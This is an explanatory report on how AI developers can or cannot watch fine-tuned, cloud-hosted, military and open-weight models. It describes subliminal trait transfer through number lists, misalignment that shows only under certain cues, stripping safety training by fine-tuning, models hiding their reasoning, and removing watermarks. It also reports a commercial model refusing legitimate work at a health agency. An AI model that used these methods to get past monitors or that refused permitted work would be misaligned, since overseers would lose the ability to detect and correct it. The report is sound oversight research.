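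### Preferences passed on through numbers

A careful reader can find something wrong in a training file of insecure code. Alex Cloud and co-authors (2025) used training data without even that clue in an experiment on what they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, the answer was often owls.

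Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in the original experiments, Cloud and co-authors reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. A reviewer at OpenAI would have seen only lists of numbers.

Cloud and co-authors concluded that this works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Treat all of a model's weights as one point in space. Suppose the teacher is a distance *ε* from the shared base, in a direction *d* of length 1, and the student takes a step *δ* away from that base when it trains on the numbers. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by:

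|δ|² − 2ε(δ · d)

The term δ · d is positive when the student's step points at least partly towards the teacher. If the step is small enough, the second term then outweighs the first and the student moves closer to the teacher. For example, if the teacher is 1 unit away and the student takes a step of 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees to the teacher's direction, the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.91. The student moves towards the teacher's weights as a whole, including whatever makes the teacher like owls. A student with a different base starts from different weights, where the same direction may have nothing to do with owls.

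This argument assumes a teacher whose weights have changed. The owl-loving teacher only had an instruction in its prompt, so the argument fits that experiment loosely, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference did pass between different base models, but only weakly.

The effect also depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they called the effect an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues corrected this finding by tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank. After training on 25,800 number lists from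 a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student that had trained all its weights did so 3% of the time, although training on much more data could produce the effect there too.

The smaller add-ons are therefore riskier here, and commercial services use them because they cost less. Microsoft Foundry uses LoRA, a method that trains add-ons of this kind. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

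A student can also pick up traits more harmful than a love of owls. When Egler and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a misaligned teacher, the student gave harmful answers. An outsider would have some trouble doing this deliberately, since it may require a misaligned teacher with the same base model as the student. It could also happen by accident if a customer trained a new model on the answers of an older variant with unnoticed faults.

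### Testing with the right questions

A developer that can't predict behaviour from the data can test the tuned model, but it is hard to know what to ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

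The same thing happened with insecure code. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 22.3% when the test included an instruction to format answers as Python strings.

This result casts doubt on some reassuring findings. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat became noticeably misaligned, but the other five may have needed the right cue to show it. The educational control from the original experiment is also less reliable than it seemed, because GPT-4.1 models trained on that version became misaligned when the test questions mentioned educational purposes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which models trained on the educational version scored above the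 untouched model.

A company that runs its own fine-tuning service is well placed to deal with this, because it has the training file and can write test questions that resemble it. An outside tester without the file would have no reason to mention fish. The developer should also test with the customer's usual system instructions. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system instructions from its training and in 12.9% with none. Feng and colleagues note that direct questions can also miss a preference that shows up when the model writes a story.

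Schreiber and Goldstein suggest testing during training as well as afterwards. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's customers get a copy of the model only after each complete pass through the data, but OpenAI could check more often. However, one early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

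### Comparing the models' internal activity

The developer has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it can look for changes that test questions haven't revealed. Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, then strengthened or weakened the top ones to see which affected behaviour.

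Of 2.1 million features, one they named "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the behavioural tests still found no misalignment at that level. Vetter and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and similar traits in four open-weight models.

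A perfect score on a researcher's own set of models does not establish the false-alarm rate for real customers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and that brief training on narrow data should leave an unusually obvious change.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simpler comparison that does not need the training file. It measures how the original and fine-tuned models' activity differs on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, then converts the difference into words. Across 33 test models, compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at naming the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

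One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the comparison produced the words "cat" and "kitty". No one could have learned as much by reading the numbers, but the result comes from a single model of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, so the method may work less well when a customer's files cover many subjects.

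### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues combined several of these checks. They gave an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and had it rate the risk from 0 to 10. They tested eight harmful models and five benign ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
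|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training file, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits combined, using the training file and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Access to the training file helped most when the auditor could use it to decide what to ask. More tools did not always help, because they also led the auditor to give some benign models high scores. Combining ten audits helped a lot, presumably because the auditor can fixate on a misleading example in a single audit.

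The model trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher was the hardest to detect. When the auditor did flag this model, it often suspected the wrong method.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 10 of them are malicious. With all its tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. Staff could review that many jobs, but four or five harmful models would still go into use.

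The false-alarm rate is uncertain. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% rate is one false alarm, and five models can't represent the variety of a real service's customers. Some alarms may also have been justified. One of the "benign" models had been trained on insecure code for educational purposes, a kind of data that Dubiński and colleagues later found could cause misalignment.

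### Watching the tuned model in use

Egler and colleagues left monitoring live traffic to future work, so their detection rates cover only checks made before release. Live monitoring could catch some of what those checks miss, because a user may happen to supply a cue that no tester thought of, such as a mention of a fishing trip.

A tuned model's ID also links each request to the model's training file. If the accounting firm trained a model on tax questions and most requests to it later concerned computer intrusions, OpenAI would have good reason to investigate. OpenAI could also disable that one model and leave the firm's other services running.

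### When the customer can download the result

Some services train open-weight models for customers and let them take the finished weights away. The service still receives the training file and can run all the same checks before it hands over the model. After that, it loses most of its view unless the customer also pays it to host the model:

| | Developer hosts the tuned model | Customer downloads it |
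|---|---|---|
| Who has the training file | Developer | Training service |
| Who can test before release | Developer | Training service |
| Who can log later requests | Developer, within its retention rules | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can compare internal activity | Developer | Training service and customer |
| Who can withdraw the model | Developer | Nobody, once the customer has a copy |

If another company developed the original model, that company may see none of this. The service's test results also apply only to the version it delivered, which the customer can train further without telling anyone.

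One safety advantage of downloading is that customers and outside researchers can examine the weights themselves instead of relying on the developer. Schreiber and Goldstein could save and test their open-weight models every few training steps, but not GPT-4o. For GPT-4o they had to use a lower learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

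## Models run on machines the developer does not control

A developer can let another organisation run its model without publishing the weights. That organisation might be Amazon, a bank or an army, and its contract normally forbids copying or sharing the model. The developer depends on the organisation for most of what it learns about how the model is used.

Contracts vary, but these are the usual arrangements, starting with the one closest to the developer:

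| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who runs classifiers | How updates arrive | Can the developer stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Cloud company and customer | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company installs a new version | Through the cloud company |
| Government cloud | Agency and its contractors | Depends on the contract | After government testing | Depends on the contract |
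| Customer's data centre | Customer | Customer | Over a network connection | Perhaps, by ending a licence |
| Network cut off from the internet | Customer | Customer | Staff carry them in | No |
| Device in the field | Whoever has the device | Software on the device, if any | When the device reconnects | Not while it is offline |

### Buying Claude or GPT from a cloud company

Suppose the accounting firm with the tax-help app buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs many developers' models. The woman's question goes from the firm's server to Amazon's and normally no further. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Bedrock has a separate deployment account for each developer in each region, and the developers cannot access these accounts.

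Amazon runs its own classifiers on the text and looks for customers who repeatedly break its rules or the developer's. AWS says it may share "classifier metrics" with developers. Anthropic might therefore learn that requests for malware on Bedrock rose in October, but not be able to read any of them.

In April 2026, Amazon's documentation said that abuse detection was fully automatic and that nobody reviewed customers' text. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Amazon might store or review text in limited circumstances. Amazon probably made this change because of Anthropic's June retention rule.

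Google Cloud says that it also logs no prompts to other developers' models by default. The Claude models covered by Anthropic's rule are an exception. Google Cloud can share logs for specific advanced models with certain developers, to help customers meet their obligations to those developers. Anthropic says that text retained under its rule stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic apparently does not receive a routine copy.

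Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under different arrangements. When Microsoft runs a model itself, as it does with OpenAI's, it says its own systems and staff analyse text for signs of abuse. An answer on the company's forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), says Microsoft keeps this text for up to 30 days and OpenAI cannot access it. According to another answer on Microsoft Q&A, when a customer buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles the customer's identity and billing.

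Amazon's customers can make a similar choice without noticing it when they choose between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. The two are separate products, and Anthropic holds the text retained on Claude Platform on AWS.

| Product | Who runs the model | What the developer may get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Classifier metrics |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Retained text |
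| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Perhaps logs, for specific models |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | No access to stored text |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Prompts and answers |

A cloud company can monitor as well as a developer can, and it may know more about the customer, such as which other servers the customer rents. But each company holds only part of the evidence, as in the distillation campaigns.

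Cloud customers can also ask for less monitoring. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of human review, and acknowledged in a 2025 version of its documentation that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft still notifies these customers of possible abuse and expects them to respond to avoid losing service.

### Data centres, sealed networks and devices

Some customers will not send their text to a cloud company. Google offers them Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's hardware and software in the customer's own building. It comes in a version that stays connected to Google and an air-gapped version, with no connection to the internet or to Google. Mistral and Cohere, two developers that sell heavily to businesses, also install models on customers' machines.

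If the accounting firm ran a model on its own machines, the woman's question would never leave the firm. The firm could log her name, her question, the answer and the tax return she eventually filed, which is more than any developer could collect through an API. The developer would know which model it had sold and could test it before delivery, but after that it would hear about problems mainly when the firm called for technical support.

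Repairs also take longer. If a developer discovers that a certain phrase defeats its model's safeguards, it could add a filter to its own API the same day. A bank running the model on its own machines might spend two weeks testing the update, and staff on a sealed network might wait months for the next approved delivery. The delay matters less on a sealed network than on a public service, because only the customer's own people can reach the model to exploit the flaw. It would still matter if the model itself were misbehaving.

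A developer could stop a model remotely by building in a licence that expires unless someone renews it. But hospitals and navies are unlikely to accept software that might stop working because a supplier did not respond.

A device in the field, such as a drone, is even harder to monitor. It may have little storage for logs and no spare computing power for a classifier, and an enemy may destroy it before anyone reads its logs.

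### What Anthropic could see on military networks

The best-documented case is the use of Anthropic's Claude by the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. A contract dispute in early 2026 led to two lawsuits in which Anthropic had to explain what it could see and change.

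In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company told an appeals court that it has no continuing access to Claude once a partner deploys it for military operations. It cannot run or read classifiers there, and it can influence the model only before deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives more detail:

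- Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block an answer.
- Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts.
- A deployed model stays as it is. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before they approve it.
- Anthropic cannot shut the model down.

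Anthropic had good reason to play down its control, since the department had accused it of having too much. But the department offered no evidence against Anthropic's account, and eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Anthropic could still learn about military use through conversation. According to the department, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor questioned Claude's use in an operation. The department later cited this as a sign of hostility, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told it that the company did not object to that use.

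The company could also not know about very serious matters. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know.

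### The dispute over a supplier's veto

Anthropic's terms for the department banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all of its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two bans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems.

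The department argued that commanders and elected officials decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them at the moment it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Anthropic would have learned from such calls about uses it could not otherwise see, but an officer under missile attack can hardly be expected to wait for the company to answer.

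Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a broader version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over the system's lawful uses.

This argument is strong against a real-time veto but much weaker against the terms Anthropic had, because the company could not enforce them. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the model might have refused, but Anthropic would have received no alert and could not have cut off access. Anthropic also accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the move.

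In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. This second worry is more reasonable, because the department can test a model before using it but may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that many other technology suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update.

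The court struck down the designation on 27 August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government has urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

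The department had meanwhile been replacing Claude. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a military intelligence system from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. In early March, the department had given itself 180 days to remove the model, and it missed that deadline even though it was in charge of the machines.

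Michael now wants several suppliers instead of one, so that the military does not depend on a model that falls behind. Each developer will probably be able to see less as a result. If an analyst uses one company's model to summarise intercepted messages and another's to rank the people in them, only the department can see both steps.

### OpenAI's plan to check for itself

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day Hegseth announced his decision. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, for four reasons:

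- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field.
- OpenAI runs the safety system around them and decides what it contains.
- OpenAI can update the classifiers in that system.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

OpenAI said this design would let it "independently verify" that the department kept within the limits. It said other developers, by contrast, had relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports that second claim, since Anthropic's policy for the department was only a contract term.

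If the design works as described, OpenAI can observe far more than Anthropic could. A classifier could flag a request to steer armed drones, and OpenAI could improve the classifier when it missed one. But permitted and forbidden uses can look alike. Suppose an analyst uploads 10,000 phone records and asks which phone owners attended the same three meetings. The file may not show whether the owners are Americans, how the government got the records or whether a court approved the search. A cleared OpenAI researcher could ask, but would have to rely on the analyst's answer.

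The contract makes the classifier's task harder because it permits "all lawful purposes" and defines several of its limits in terms of existing laws and policies. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers, but a prompt rarely shows whether surveillance is intentional. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. That requirement is easier to check because it depends on who the customer is.

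OpenAI says that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. It does prevent a drone from using the model after losing its radio link, but a drone with a working link could still receive targets from a model in a data centre. The contract forbids the model to direct weapons independently only where law or policy requires human control.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He wrote it on the day OpenAI announced the deal that his own company had lost, but Fortune (2026) also reported criticism from many AI researchers and policy experts. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had published only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not check its claims.

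OpenAI replied to such doubts by pointing to its control of the safety system, its staff on the project and its right to end the contract if the department broke the terms. In September its spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement contains the three limits. These answers describe what OpenAI is entitled to do, but not what its classifiers have found or whether anyone has tested them with a simulated violation.

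The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands. These engineers may hear about uses that no classifier would recognise, but their job is to help the military use the system. Secrecy rules would presumably also stop them from telling most of their colleagues what they learned.

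The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The heading fits OpenAI's account, but outsiders cannot tell whether the section gives OpenAI a right to inspect logs or only to attend meetings. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their contracts covering classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may have one.

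### Contracts, audits and training

A developer that cannot observe its model has to rely on other protections. Contract terms are the simplest. An honest customer can see from them what to avoid, and the developer has a reason to end the contract if a journalist or whistleblower reveals a violation. If the model is on a sealed network, though, the customer may keep running it after the contract ends.

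Contracts can also provide for sharing information. The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 allowed the department to give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. These could help a developer find where its model performs badly, but the department chooses what to share and is unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own misconduct.

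The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their models for the department. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments.

An independent auditor could use the customer's logs if the customer kept them and the auditor had the necessary clearance. The auditor would need to choose carefully which conversations to read. If 50 of an agency's million conversations in a year broke the rules, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. An auditor who read the 1,000 with the highest risk scores would find 25, if half of the violations were among them. Claude Gov already records such scores, and a cleared inspector could perhaps read them, although Anthropic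 cannot.

Training is the only protection that stays with the model wherever it runs. A model trained to refuse certain requests will normally do so even on an isolated network or a drone, but the developer cannot see how often it refuses or whether it was right to. The model also has to rely on what the user tells it, so an analyst who describes a list of Americans as foreign suspects may get help that the model would otherwise refuse.

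Refusals can stop legitimate work too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it would not answer some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently, partly so that it will handle classified documents that the commercial version might refuse.

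The D.C. Circuit took a harsher view of refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently in the same incident. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought a developer legally "manipulates" a product when it trains restrictions into it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motive did not matter. Under this ruling, a military supplier that trains limits into its model because it cannot monitor the model's use may give the government grounds for exclusion.

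The department has also tried to buy models that refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. The phrase could mean anything from fewer mistaken refusals, like those at the health agency, to a model with hardly any limits. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

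## Open weights and the indirect evidence of their use

Anyone can download open weights, often without giving a name, whereas a developer that licenses a model to a bank or an army knows who has it. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear from the people who download it, so it has to learn about the model's use from other people's records and from whatever becomes public.

### What ends at download

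Suppose the accounting firm with the tax-help app downloads one of OpenAI's open models and runs it on a computer in its office. OpenAI gets no log of the woman's question, as with any model on the firm's own machines. In this case, OpenAI also does not know that the firm has the model.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer's usual controls, such as rate limits, bans, updates and withdrawal, do not work on a copy that somebody else runs. OpenAI cannot cut off the accounting firm by banning its account, because the firm runs the model without one. If OpenAI discovered a prompt that defeated the model's safeguards, it could publish a corrected version, but the firm would have to hear about it and choose to install it, and a criminal would keep the old version.

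People also train downloaded models further, merge them with other models, compress them for cheaper hardware or connect them to tools, and may then upload the results for others to change again. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about modified versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

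### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. They were its first open language models since GPT-2, according to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*. The smaller model can run with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger fits on one data-centre chip. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

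OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before the release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b for two purposes:

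- *To stop refusing.* Further training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.
- *To become more dangerous.* For biology, they trained it to browse the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, among other tasks. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

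Even the altered model generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version could not match experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version came within three percentage points of o3 on one set of puzzles, but no model completed any of the simulated attacks on a whole network.

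OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what attackers could already download.

The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models. The conclusion also depended on timing, since Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer is allowed to publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, the danger can keep rising without any single release looking reckless.

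METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it says it adopted 9 of METR's 17. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance but did not share them, so METR could not check the standard OpenAI applied.

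OpenAI did not train the reasoning text of its gpt-oss models to look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that a model trained this way could learn to hide its thinking and still misbehave. The decision was meant to help whoever ran the models. An accounting firm running gpt-oss, for example, could check the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, although OpenAI could not see it.

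OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT, but apparently not one for gpt-oss. The public evidence of how gpt-oss is used comes mostly from others, including traffic records from a model-routing service and a ransomware sample. OpenAI later compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use, but nobody has done the same for its prediction that gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

### Downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

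The most accessible figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. It counts a download when a computer requests a particular file, often a small configuration file, from a model's page. An automated test system that fetches a model 200 times a day can therefore add 200 downloads, while a company that fetches it once and copies it to 5,000 laptops adds one.

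Lists of derivatives are more useful for safety. Toh and Jain write that public repositories hold millions of models, and that many are altered versions of comparatively few originals. Someone who uploads an altered model can name the original on its page. If they don't, researchers can sometimes infer the original from the weights.

A developer can search these lists for versions of its model that people advertise as "uncensored", download them and test what they will do. Such versions exist for many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note. Testing them gives the developer some information about changes to its model that it would otherwise lack. But a search finds only the versions people choose to publish, and a criminal group that trains a model for its own use has no reason to upload it.

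A developer can also make people register before they download the weights. It then knows who took the first copies, but any of those people can pass the files on.

### Traffic at hosts and routers

Many people use open models through a hosting company, which has to receive their prompts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of such traffic, analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, the gateway described earlier. Most of the data covers the 13 months to November 2025.

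The researchers did not have the prompts or answers. They used records of each request's time, model, size and use of tools, and took the user's location from the billing address. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google service that assigns topics. The service received at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it would classify a long document by its opening, even if a dangerous question came at the end.

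Open models accounted for about a third of the tokens by late 2025. OpenAI's open models processed 1.65 trillion tokens in less than four months, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek's over the whole period. OpenAI could learn from these figures that gpt-oss was popular, but not whether anyone had used it to plan a crime.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between hundreds of models, so they may use open models more than other businesses do. Companies that run a model themselves or deal directly with a host do not appear in the data. The authors work at OpenRouter and at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Outsiders can see less of the data. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study based on usage data that OpenRouter displays publicly, notes that some apps do not allow their data to be displayed.

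The host can observe far more than these researchers could. If the accounting firm rents access to gpt-oss from a hosting company, the host can log the woman's question, run a classifier on it and ban the firm, just as OpenAI could with a closed model. The host decides whether to do any of this. OpenRouter offered models from more than 60 providers in 2025, so a customer banned by one could try another, and none of them would have to tell OpenAI.

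### Scanning the internet for model servers

Researchers can find some privately run models by looking for servers that their owners have left open. Ollama, a popular free program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting can open it to the internet, and it has no built-in password check. A scanner contacts every public address on the port Ollama uses and requests a list of installed models from each server that responds.

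In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, reports a scan it ran with Censys, which maps the internet. The Hacker News (2026) covered the report in January and put China's share of the exposed servers at a little over 30%. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year.

| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
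| Period | 293 days | A year, to 13 February 2026 |
| Total found | 175,108 hosts | 152,137 addresses |
| Seen only once | 36% | 26.4% (on one day only) |
| Seen persistently | About 23,000 hosts | 10.3% (on at least 90 days) |

The number of servers open at any one time is probably in the low tens of thousands, well below the totals. On the last day of the study by Xu and colleagues, only 16,059 addresses responded, about a tenth of the total. The totals can also count one server many times, since a home computer whose internet provider gives it a new address every week could count as 52 servers in a year.

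SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call tools, which could let a stranger do more than generate text. At least 201 gave the model a standard set of instructions to ignore its safety training. But for up to 19% of hosts, the researchers could not establish what kind of network they were on or who ran them.

A scan does not reveal what people ask the models. Researchers can collect some prompts with a honeypot, a decoy server that records the requests it receives. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes one that imitates an exposed model server. However, its visitors are looking for other people's servers, so their requests provide little evidence about people who use their own. A scan may also find a server that isn't running the model itself, because Ollama can forward requests to models in the cloud.

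Scans and router records also cover different models. The three most common families in the SentinelLABS scan were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, often in versions small enough for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter. One likely reason, given by Solaiman and colleagues, is that running DeepSeek v3 takes about eight data-centre chips, so most people who want it need a host. Relying on either source alone would give the wrong idea of which open models matter most. Both also miss well-run private servers, which are behind a firewall and send nothing to a router.

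Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners repaired servers that had known security flaws. For each of five flaws, owners had upgraded the server at between 0.43% and 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses. These flaws were in Ollama rather than in the models, and the count excludes servers that were upgraded after their address changed. Still, the result is discouraging for a developer that hopes people will replace a faulty model with a safer version.

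### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer could also look for its model's output in public. A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text as the work of a particular model. In a common design, it works like this:

1. Before choosing each token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. It makes green tokens slightly more likely, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
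3. Later, someone with the key repeats the division for each token in a suspicious text and counts the green ones.

A person who doesn't have the key will use green tokens about half the time. If a text has *n* tokens and *g* of them are green, this score measures how surprising the count is:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and the chance of getting that many by luck is less than one in 100 million. If somebody rewrites half of the text, the count might fall to 120 and z to 2.8. A count that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000, so a teacher who checked 1,000 honest essays at that threshold could expect about three false accusations.

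Someone who has a model's weights can avoid the watermark altogether. The model only calculates how likely each token is, and separate software then chooses one. A developer that hosts the model controls that software, but a person who downloads the weights can use software that doesn't apply the watermark. Developers can instead try to train the watermark's preference for green tokens into the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that people can remove such watermarks by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs.

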